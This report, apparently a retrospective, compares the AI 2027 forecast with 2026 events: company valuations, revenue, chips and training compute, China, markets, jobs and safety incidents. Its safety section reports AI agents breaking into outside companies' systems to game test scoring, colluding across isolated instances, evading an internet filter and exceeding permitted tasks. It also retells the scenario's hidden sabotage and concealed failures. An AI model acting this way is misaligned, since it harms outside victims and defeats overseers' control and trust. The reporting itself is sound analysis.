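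The scenario's valuation passes $1.75 trillion between mid-August and mid-September 2026, depending on whether it ends the year at $3 trillion or $2.5 trillion. That is 16.4 to 17.3 months after publication. Anthropic took 19.5 months to reach the same valuation, so its pace was 0.84 to 0.89 times the scenario's, about the same as for OpenAI's round in March. To reach the scenario's year-end figure, Anthropic's shares would have to rise by at least 43% in six weeks.

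### Why valuation lagged when revenue did not

Investors in AI 2027 pay far more for each dollar of revenue than real investors do. The scenario's fictional company is worth $2.5 trillion, or 45 times its annualized revenue of $55 billion. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter. OpenAI's November round valued it at about 25 times the Financial Times revenue figure, down from the multiple of 34 that PitchBook (2026) reported in July. At 45 times revenue, Anthropic would be worth about $3.1 trillion, which is more than the scenario's $2.5 trillion, so the lower multiple accounts for the whole shortfall in its valuation.

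Investors had reasons to pay less. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That total is 13 times its annualized revenue. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes growing doubts that such spending will pay off. The scenario's leading company is also clearly ahead of its rivals, while Anthropic and OpenAI compete closely for the same customers.

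Valuation is a poor measure of AI progress because it is based on the profits investors expect, so it also reflects interest rates, competition and investors' mood. During the autumn, investors discussed prices for Anthropic ranging from $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion, a difference that no change in its models explains.

### What revenue shows about AI

The AI Futures Project calls revenue and valuation "decent indicators of the real-world value that AI is providing". Kokotajlo went further in a reply to Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, arguing that revenue is quite directly related to AI's real-world abilities. Lifland wrote in a comment that revenue growth should count for far more than stories about businesses struggling to adopt AI. In August 2026, the authors added revenue to time horizons and coding uplift as a method for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. All three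 methods gave similar dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Revenue has advantages over a benchmark as a measure of AI progress. Customers pay for help with their own work, so memorized answers to a public test don't bring in revenue. Revenue also has no upper limit, unlike a benchmark score.

Newman agreed that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $60 billion in annualized revenue. But he thought it was remarkably low for AI as capable as benchmarks such as METR's time horizons suggested. He would expect this gap if AI is hard to fit into businesses and its abilities are more uneven than the scores suggest.

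The total has since roughly doubled to about $118 billion, counting Anthropic's $68 billion and the lower estimate for OpenAI. That is enough to pay 1.2 million people $100,000 a year. Newman's argument still holds, because this is a small amount if AI can do week-long tasks in many professions.

However, low revenue doesn't prove that AI is of little use, because competition can keep prices far below what the work is worth to customers. For example, the translation of Bun cost far less than three engineers' pay for a year, so the revenue from it greatly understates how much work the AI did.

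High revenue can also overstate how useful AI is, since companies may pay for it before they know whether it helps. At the software company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose far faster than output. But brief experiments can't account for most of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Over the same year, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900.

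Anthropic achieved this growth without selling far below cost. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after a profit in the second. Its net loss for the first nine months was much larger, at $104 billion, but most of that was an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss as the shares rose in value. OpenAI's revenue is weaker evidence of what customers would pay if prices had to cover costs. FutureSearch reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, although much of any AI company's spending goes on developing future models.

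Revenue was ahead of the scenario, while time horizons were far behind its authors' curve. AI companies were therefore earning more from a given level of measured ability than the authors had expected. A revenue pace of 1.3 doesn't mean that AI improved 1.3 times as fast as in AI 2027. Dean expected the money to come increasingly from "drop-in remote workers", AIs that could take over a person's whole job, but in 2026 much of it seems to have come from tools that programmers and office workers supervise.

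## Did data centres, chips and training runs grow as forecast?

Spending on data centres grew faster than AI 2027 forecast. At the end of 2025, the world's stock of AI chips was about as large as forecast, and OpenAI had almost exactly the electrical power that the scenario gave OpenBrain, but about 30% less computing power. Training runs fell furthest short of the forecast. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a real model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which is half the total for the scenario's Agent-0.

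These four quantities are easy to confuse. Spending is the money companies pay in a year, often for chips that will not run until the next year. The chip stock is all the chips in operation on a given day, whenever their owners bought them. Power is the electricity those chips can draw, and it can grow more slowly than computing capacity if newer chips are more efficient. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a single model. A company can double its chips without training a larger model, and by 2025 companies were apparently doing something like that.

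### Spending

AI 2027 predicted that annual spending on data centres would double to $400 billion by early 2026. Dean also gives $400 billion for 2025 but puts 2024 at $270 billion, so by his figures the increase is about 50% instead of a doubling. He forecast $600 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027.

The usual real-world comparison is the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Tom's Hardware put their total at $410 billion for 2025 and, after first-quarter results, their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports that the plans had reached $745 billion by late July. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they slipped to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, partly because suppliers were late in delivering capacity to Microsoft. The four companies had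 spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, and they will end the year at about $725 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) calls this nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Dean expected AI spending to grow 2.2-fold over the same period.

The four companies' total doesn't match what Dean was forecasting, which was the whole world's spending on AI. The total includes spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. The total also leaves out every other company, including Oracle, which spent about $56 billion in its last fiscal year and expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the current one, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and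 Oracle*. If a fifth of the four companies' spending has nothing to do with AI, the rest comes to about $580 billion, and adding Oracle alone would bring the total above Dean's $600 billion. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected the world's AI spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, which is Dean's figure for 2027.

Some of the extra money went on higher prices. Meta attributed one budget increase to rising component costs, and Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Dean had expected the cost of an H100-equivalent to fall from $25,000 to $20,000. Spending on this scale is also becoming harder to sustain. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in, although Fitzgerald still thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion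 in 2027.

Epoch AI's $1 trillion is a rate for one year, so it isn't comparable with the "$1T" of "global AI capex" in the web edition's panel for 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues label the panel's figure as a cost of ownership, and Dean's tables suggest that it covers four years of purchases. Multiplying each year's new chips from 2023 to 2026 by that year's cost per chip gives a total of about $1.1 trillion. They label the panel's $200 billion for OpenBrain as a cost of ownership too, and it isn't an annual budget either.

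### The world's chips

Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Dean's figure is between the number sold and the number running, so it was about right.

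Dean's forecast for 2025 was partly lucky. He started from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold. Epoch AI thinks it roughly tripled in 2025, which implies a starting stock of fewer than 7 million, so his high starting figure and low growth rate cancelled out. For 2026, Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow two- to threefold, which would take the running stock from 16 million to between 32 million and 48 million. Dean's forecast of 40 million is in the middle of that range.

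Dean's power forecast was also close. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that chips equal to more than 15 million H100s needed over 10 GW. At the same rate, 20 million would need about 13 GW, compared with his 15 GW. AI's power demand would have to almost triple in a year to reach the 38 GW in the web edition's panel by the end of 2026. Dean's own figure of 29 GW is more plausible because newer chips do more work per watt.

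### OpenBrain and OpenAI

OpenAI is the best company to compare with OpenBrain because it has disclosed its total power. Its year-end total tripled from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024, then roughly tripled again to 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 2025 figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

| | OpenBrain | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Power, end of 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW |
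| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 800 watts | About 1,100 watts |
| Cost of computing, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (reported) |
| Cost of computing, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion (planned) |
| Power, end of 2026 | 6 GW | 5 to 6 GW (outside forecasts) |

To make the conversion, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending and gives 1.64 million. The two methods' similar results make it unlikely that OpenAI had 2.5 million. Of the five companies Epoch AI studied, only Google DeepMind has a 90% interval that reaches OpenBrain's level, and it barely does.

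OpenAI had fewer chips for the same power because real chips need more electricity than Dean assumed. He allowed 1,000 watts for each H100 in a data centre, while Epoch AI estimates 1,453 watts, including the rest of the computing equipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips need about 2,090 watts each and do the work of 2.5 H100s, or about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. Even a company with only Blackwell chips would therefore fall slightly short of OpenBrain's efficiency, and OpenAI still had many older chips on long rental contracts.

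In the scenario, the leading company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 30% shortfall equals a delay of three to four months. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so it may have been catching up with the scenario in 2026. The 5 to 6 GW in the table comes from third-party forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May. Those forecasts gave the same range for Anthropic.

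The power figures may also measure different things. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 GW most likely covers only the computing equipment. Cooling and other losses would add 10% to 70%, bringing the total to between 2.1 and 3.2 GW. If OpenBrain's 2 GW includes these losses, OpenAI had more power than OpenBrain at the end of 2025.

### One site or many

AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's data centres as a network of campuses across the United States, so their 2 GW should be compared with a company's total capacity, not with its largest site. The largest site can hold less than half of the total. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, of which about 470,000 were at its main campus in Indiana. In September 2026, nine months after OpenBrain has 2 GW in the scenario, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the world's largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW. That is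 less than half of OpenBrain's capacity, but it doesn't show that the forecast was too high, because Colossus 2 is a single site.

Total capacity can overstate how large a model a company could train. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so distant sites need very fast connections to work on one model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has spent billions of dollars on fibre-optic cable to make its campuses work almost like a single site. OpenAI rents its chips from several companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Dean thought OpenAI's data centres were probably too poorly connected in 2024 for a training run much larger than 100,000 H100s could do in four months.

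### How OpenBrain could reach 10²⁸ FLOP

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, their utilisation (the share of their top speed that they achieve in practice) and the length of the run. OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. AI 2027 allows 150 days, or about 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds. At 31% utilisation, which is within the range Dean uses, the result is

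2.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.31 × 1.3 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁸ FLOP.

Reaching 10²⁸ FLOP would take every chip OpenBrain has for 150 days, leaving none for customers or research. Dean expected the leading company to use only 40% of its computing power for training. At that share, 150 days of training produce about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is his figure for Agent-1. The 10²⁸ in the story is therefore the most the data centres could produce in that time, not the amount used to train the next model.

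By the same formula, a training run of Agent-0's size (10²⁷ FLOP) takes about 257,000 H100-equivalents for 150 days at 30% utilisation. That was two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024, but only 15% at the end of 2025. A lack of chips therefore can't explain why OpenAI hadn't done such a run by then, though poor connections between sites might.

Such a run can't be ruled out. The AI Futures Project judged that computing power had grown mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. It guessed that no run had used far more computing power than GPT-4.5's, but it was very uncertain. Companies no longer publish these figures, and Epoch AI says it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Some outside estimates of the computing power used to train Grok 4 are far higher than Epoch AI's.

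AI 2027's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for training Agent-0 was close to the existing trend. Epoch AI found that the compute in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2022, and three more years of that growth would give between 1.3 × 10²⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁷. Agent-0's figure is slightly below that range, and Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ is well below it.

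### Where the compute went

Serving users took a larger share of OpenAI's computing power than Dean had expected. He forecast 30% for the leading company in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half, to serve around a billion people. Even that estimate probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

The other half went to research and development, where experiments seem to have used far more than Dean estimated. He put their share of all computing power at 4% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Part of the gap may come from definitions. Dean has a separate category for generating artificial training data and counts attempts at larger models as training, while Epoch AI may count an abandoned attempt as research.

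By a rough calculation, OpenAI had little compute for any one model in 2025. If its computing power grew steadily through the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which could do about 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the year at 30% utilisation. Half of that was for research and development. If, as in 2024, less than half of the research compute went to final training runs, those runs had at most about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP between them. OpenAI released several models in 2025, and one of them would have needed about half of this total to match Agent-0.

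Companies also shifted training compute from pre-training towards reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Dean expected this shift, forecasting that later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, would use half of all training compute in 2025 and 60% in 2026. The shift makes large compute totals harder to reach. Dean assumed that chips achieve about 35% of their top speed in pre-training and only 20% in the later stages, so the same chips do 43% fewer operations in the same time. If OpenAI built GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the base model of GPT-4o, as the AI Futures Project believes, it could also improve its products several times without one very large run.

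### Similar abilities from smaller runs

If the largest training run in early 2026 was still about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it was an eighth of the size of Agent-1's, a delay of 16 to 18 months at the historical growth rate. But the size of the largest run was a poor guide to what models could do. The models of February 2026 arrived on time and fitted the written description of Agent-1 fairly well, although their time horizons were much shorter than the scenario's curve implied.

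One explanation is that companies got more ability out of each operation than AI 2027 assumed, through better algorithms and better training tasks. Another is that they used the compute instead for the experiments that produced those improvements. The second explanation would imply a smaller forecasting error, because OpenAI's total computing power was only a few months behind OpenBrain's. AI 2027 would then have been roughly right about the resources and wrong mainly about how companies would divide them. Both explanations are probably partly true, but public data can't show how much each contributed.

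The AI Futures Project treats computing power as a weak sign of progress. It writes that most of its uncertainty about timing concerns how capable AI systems will be with a given amount of compute, so it did not want its seven compute predictions to dominate the overall grade.

Training runs have been small, but companies now have the chips for much larger ones. By the formula above, Colossus 2 alone could probably do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 150 days, assuming it needs as much power per chip as OpenAI does. If companies have only postponed larger runs, those runs may still bring large gains in 2027. But if larger runs are no longer worth the money, they are a weaker route to better models than AI 2027 assumed.

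The division of compute also matters because Dean forecasts that experiments will grow from 6% of the leading company's computing power in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, when AI researchers need chips to test their many ideas. Part of the scenario's acceleration depends on that sixfold increase. If OpenAI already spends a quarter or more of its computing power on experiments, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, it has much less room to raise that share, and would have to add chips to get most of any further increase in computing power for experiments.

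## Did the scenario's 2026 events in China, jobs and safety happen?

Most of AI 2027's political and economic events for 2026 had not happened by early December. American stocks were up 8% instead of the predicted 30%, marches against AI drew hundreds of people instead of the predicted 10,000, and China had not visibly nationalised its AI research. The scenario was closer on how far China's models lag and on the job market for young programmers. Safety problems came earlier than it predicted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training over the following months.

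| Claim | Date in the scenario | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Mid-2026 | Cannot be known |
| China's best models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Happened, roughly |
| China begins to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | Did not happen, as far as outsiders can tell |
| China builds a central AI zone at Tianwan | Mid-2026 | Did not happen, as far as outsiders can tell |
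| Chinese spies plan to steal the best American model | Mid-2026 | Cannot be known |
| A new model is ten times cheaper than Agent-1 | Late 2026 | Partly happened |
| Stocks rise 30%, led by AI companies | Late 2026 | Did not happen |
| The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Late 2026 | Partly happened |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Did not happen |
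| The Department of Defense contracts OpenBrain directly | Late 2026 | Happened, over a year early |
| No more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Late 2025 | Probably did not hold |

### China's chips and models

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected China's computing power to double in a year, from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 to 3 million. Smuggled Nvidia chips would add 450,000, Huawei's chips 800,000 and legal imports 250,000. If 3 million is 12% of the world's total, that total is 25 million, which fits Epoch AI's estimates.

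China's share is much harder to check. A personal website, *Deep Dive · AI & National Security*, puts it at about 5%. This is weak evidence, but if the figure is right, China had only about 1.25 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, fewer than AI 2027 predicted for mid-2025.

Smuggling could make the true figure higher. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *Nvidia Stock Slides as Lawmakers Accuse Jensen Huang of Willful Blindness* (International Business Times) reports that he testified to Congress on 1 December 2026 and, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, now accepts that some chips reached China. Nobody has published a reliable count. Critics cited in *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang’s Disastrous Testimony* (Tangermann, 2026) say that as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue came from demand linked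 to China. That may include chips that Chinese companies use abroad, which AI 2027 doesn't count.

The forecast of a six-month lag in models was better. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the 2026 lag at three to six months. Both estimates compare released models, while the scenario measures the lag from OpenBrain's best models, which may still be internal. Kokotajlo and colleagues made the same point about DeepSeek's R1, which came out only a month after OpenAI's o1. They thought the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months.

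### Nationalisation and Tianwan

In AI 2027, nationalisation begins with Chinese companies sharing ideas in mid-2026. By the end of the year they also share model weights and divide tasks between their data centres. Outsiders might miss the early stage but should notice the later one, because the companies would stop acting independently.

There is little sign of the nationalisation that the scenario predicted in China. On 24 November 2026, the American government barred a Singapore unit of Alibaba from buying advanced AI chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. The ban would make little sense if Alibaba no longer obtained its own chips. In March, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave nationalisation a 9% chance in *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, which shows only that they thought it unlikely.

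China's government promotes AI strongly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of over 70% penetration by 2027 for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. But the plan is mainly about using AI throughout the economy, while the General Secretary in AI 2027 wants to win a race to AGI.

In AI 2027, over 80% of China's new chips go to a single zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant, which would leave companies such as Alibaba short of chips for their own customers. There is no public evidence of a huge AI data centre at Tianwan, but the exact site matters less than whether China is concentrating its chips anywhere.

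### The stock market

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 8.2% from 6,845.50 at the end of 2025 (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 12/31/2025*, 2025) to 7,405.98 at the close on 3 December 2026 (La Nación, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 12/3/2026*, 2026). It would have to rise another 20% in four weeks to finish the year up 30%.

AI companies weren't leading the market by then either. The technology-heavy Nasdaq was up only 6.6%, while the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, was up 12%. Nvidia, which AI 2027 names as one of the leaders, was down 25% for the year on 4 December.

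The National's *Nvidia sell-off resumes day after historic rally* (2026) reports that heavy buying of AI shares lifted the market for much of the year, until investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off. Technology outages and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections added to the worry. Huang's resignation on 12 November hurt Nvidia in particular. Its shares fell to $124.50 on 20 November, about half their high of $243.37, and jumped 31.5% when he returned three days later. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that AI shares had partly recovered by 1 December.

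The sell-off also cut Anthropic's valuation from $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading to about $1.4 trillion on 24 November. Its shares were then at $77.22, below their offer price.

Including OpenAI and Anthropic in the S&P 500 would not bring its gain anywhere near 30%. The index may leave out much of the AI boom, because OpenAI is still private and Anthropic listed its shares only in November, whereas OpenBrain helps to lead the scenario's stock market. OpenAI's valuation has risen by about $750 billion since October 2025, and Anthropic can't have gained more than its full value of $1.4 trillion. Together, that is less than 4% of the S&P 500's total value of roughly $60 trillion.

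### Young programmers

The American job market was strong overall. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since 1969, and economists expected unemployment to stay at 4.1%, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Narrowly Mixed Following Choppy Trading Day*. Xinhua reports that job openings in October were the highest since May 2024. These figures don't contradict AI 2027, in which AI takes some jobs and creates others. They also can't show what is happening to junior programmers, who are a tiny part of the workforce.

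The best evidence on young workers comes from the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare how employment has changed for workers of the same age in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. They also control for changes that affect a whole company, so that they don't blame AI for job losses at a company that is doing badly.

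An August 2025 paper found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the others. The August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", put the gap at 19%. That figure compares employment in the two groups and is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed group.

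Remote work is a rival explanation for the decline. Many jobs that AI can help with are desk jobs that people can do from home, and beginners are harder to train at a distance, so companies with remote teams may prefer experienced workers whether or not they use AI. The Stanford researchers tested this in their first version by leaving out occupations suited to remote work, and the decline remained. This is good evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation, but remote work could still account for part of the gap among programmers, nearly all of whom can work from home. Higher interest rates and the hiring boom of 2021 may also have played a part.

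"In turmoil" is a fair description of the market for junior programmers, but it was already partly true when AI 2027 came out. The first version of the Stanford study found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. In March 2026, Best Practice AI's *Daily Brief* (2026), a news digest, reported that vacancies for software engineers were rising only in senior roles. That fits the scenario's claim that people who can manage AIs do well, although vacancies don't measure pay.

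AI 2027's stated cause, that AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, is more doubtful. Manifold's traders gave it a 48% chance of being true by late 2026. A degree teaches students to work on large projects over months, and coding agents still needed people to organise that work.

### Cheaper models

The prediction that Agent-1-mini would be ten times cheaper than Agent-1 was a safe one. AI 2027 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about seven months, which is less than the time between Agent-1 in early 2026 and Agent-1-mini in late 2026.

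Real companies kept releasing small, cheap models, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. If open models were three to six months behind the frontier, by August some would have matched the February models that resemble Agent-1. Open models usually cost much less to use, but it is unclear whether any model matched the February ones at exactly a tenth of the price. In the scenario, Agent-1-mini also puts OpenBrain far ahead of its competitors, but no cheap model gave a real company such a lead in 2026.

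### Protests and defence contracts

The marches against AI were much smaller than AI 2027 predicted, and those with published figures took place outside Washington. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched in London, and hundreds marched there again in November (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*). On 17 September, dozens marched past the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic (Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). On 14 November, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to demand a US-China treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities (enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, citing AFP).

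The protesters' reasons also differed. In AI 2027, the protest comes as many people fear for their jobs, while the real marchers talked mostly about human extinction. Broader opposition to AI showed up in elections rather than on the streets. The National reports that many of the new Democrats in Congress had promised to resist data centre construction.

The Department of Defense moved faster than AI 2027 expected. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that it would use an "other transaction" agreement, a contract that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules, though they weren't at all confident about this. The department signed such an agreement with OpenAI, for up to $200 million, in June 2025, less than three months after the scenario came out. In July it announced contracts for up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

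That fulfils the PDF's prediction for late 2026. The web edition's stronger claim, that the contracts grow significantly, is harder to judge without spending figures. The work did expand in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. But the department also fell out with Anthropic that month because the company would not allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The scenario's 2026 includes no similar dispute.

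### From MechaHitler to Hugging Face

AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025, models in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as Gemini telling a user to die or the hostility of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney.

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a change that had made Grok echo extremist views in users' posts. Six days later, the Department of Defense announced its contract with xAI.

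The AI Futures Project called this a "potential counterexample" that was as extreme as the earlier incidents. It was unsure whether to count the episode, because the prediction excludes behaviour that users deliberately prompt, and Grok's was only partly prompted. The episode should probably count, because users had also provoked Sydney, and the main cause was xAI's own change. A better reason not to count it is that it happened a few months before "late 2025".

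The incidents of 2026 were more serious because AI agents acted on computers outside their companies. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

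On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

Taken literally, AI 2027's prediction is consistent with these cases, because they happened in tests or training and not in ordinary use. But the cases had real victims, and a reader who took the prediction to mean that AI's behaviour was becoming less alarming would have been badly misled about 2026. The tests were partly to blame, because an agent that a company has told to attack practice targets may mistake a real target for one of them.

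### Pauses and calls to slow down

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its permitted tasks in internal tests. Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's progress apparently did not stop for long.

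Some company leaders also began to call for slower progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

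None of this appears in AI 2027's account of 2026, in which OpenBrain works steadily on its next model. The scenario also lacks the AI talks that the United States and China agreed to hold in September. Apolo's *AI 2027 in 2026* (2026), a company blog post from June, says the American government had Anthropic's Claude Fable withdrawn soon after its release, another government intervention missing from the scenario. The model was available again by August, when researchers tested it in FM-Bench.

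The newest development came on 3 December, when emerging AI risks led the National Security Agency to urge companies to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. La Nación reports that the American government had warned of a "significant threat" to internet security that AI companies had discovered. AI 2027 predicts skilled AI hackers, but its 2026 chapters include no such threat to encryption.

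### Did safety trouble come early?

Safety problems came six months to a year earlier than in the scenario. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to escape and survive on its own. Real agents had broken into outside systems six months before that, although nobody has shown that they could have survived there for long. The scenario's first serious argument about shutting down a model comes around September 2027, a year after OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses.

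By September 2027, however, AI 2027 has Agent-4 pursuing goals of its own and secretly sabotaging research that might expose them. It doesn't try to escape, because it gains more by appearing trustworthy. The real agents of 2026, by contrast, broke into other companies' systems in ways that investigators could soon trace, and the known incidents don't show that they had a hidden long-term plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been mainly pursuing a higher score. In that respect they resembled the scenario's Agent-1, which is much weaker than Agent-4 and sometimes hides its failures to get better ratings.

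The public also found out earlier. In AI 2027, the public first hears of Agent-4 in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. Congress then issues subpoenas. In 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI by mid-September.

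## How did the sceptics and other forecasters do?

Large forecasting panels mostly underestimated AI progress, while several company leaders overestimated it. Sceptics were right that AI agents would be unreliable in 2025 and that AI would not replace much of the workforce. Those who expected language models to stop improving have been wrong so far. Many sceptical forecasts run to the end of 2027 or later.

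Some critics of AI 2027 disputed its reasoning. Titotal criticised the model behind its dates, and Naam criticised its reliance on benchmarks. These criticisms can't be scored against events, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Other critics made dated forecasts, which can be scored. The essayist Freddie deBoer did a little of both. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he refused to take predictions about AI seriously but offered AI 2027's co-author a bet on the next three years, which are not over.

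### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published *25 AI Predictions for 2025* at the start of that year and marked 17 of them as high-confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 as correct. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has reviewed his own dated predictions every year since 2018, reports that they "held up pretty well" (Brooks). Both men graded themselves, and some of Marcus's predictions were very safe, for example that copyright lawsuits would continue.

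Other predictions were more useful because prominent people were predicting the opposite. Marcus expected companies to hype agents that would be far from reliable, and they did. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu. Marcus also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. American unemployment was still about 4% in late 2026, so he was almost certainly right.

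He did worse on valuations. He wrote, with medium confidence, that 2025 "could well be the year" in which major AI companies' valuations started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October.

Marcus's most interesting forecast concerns ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Four are things an ordinary adult might do:

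- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without making up facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours

The other six are harder:

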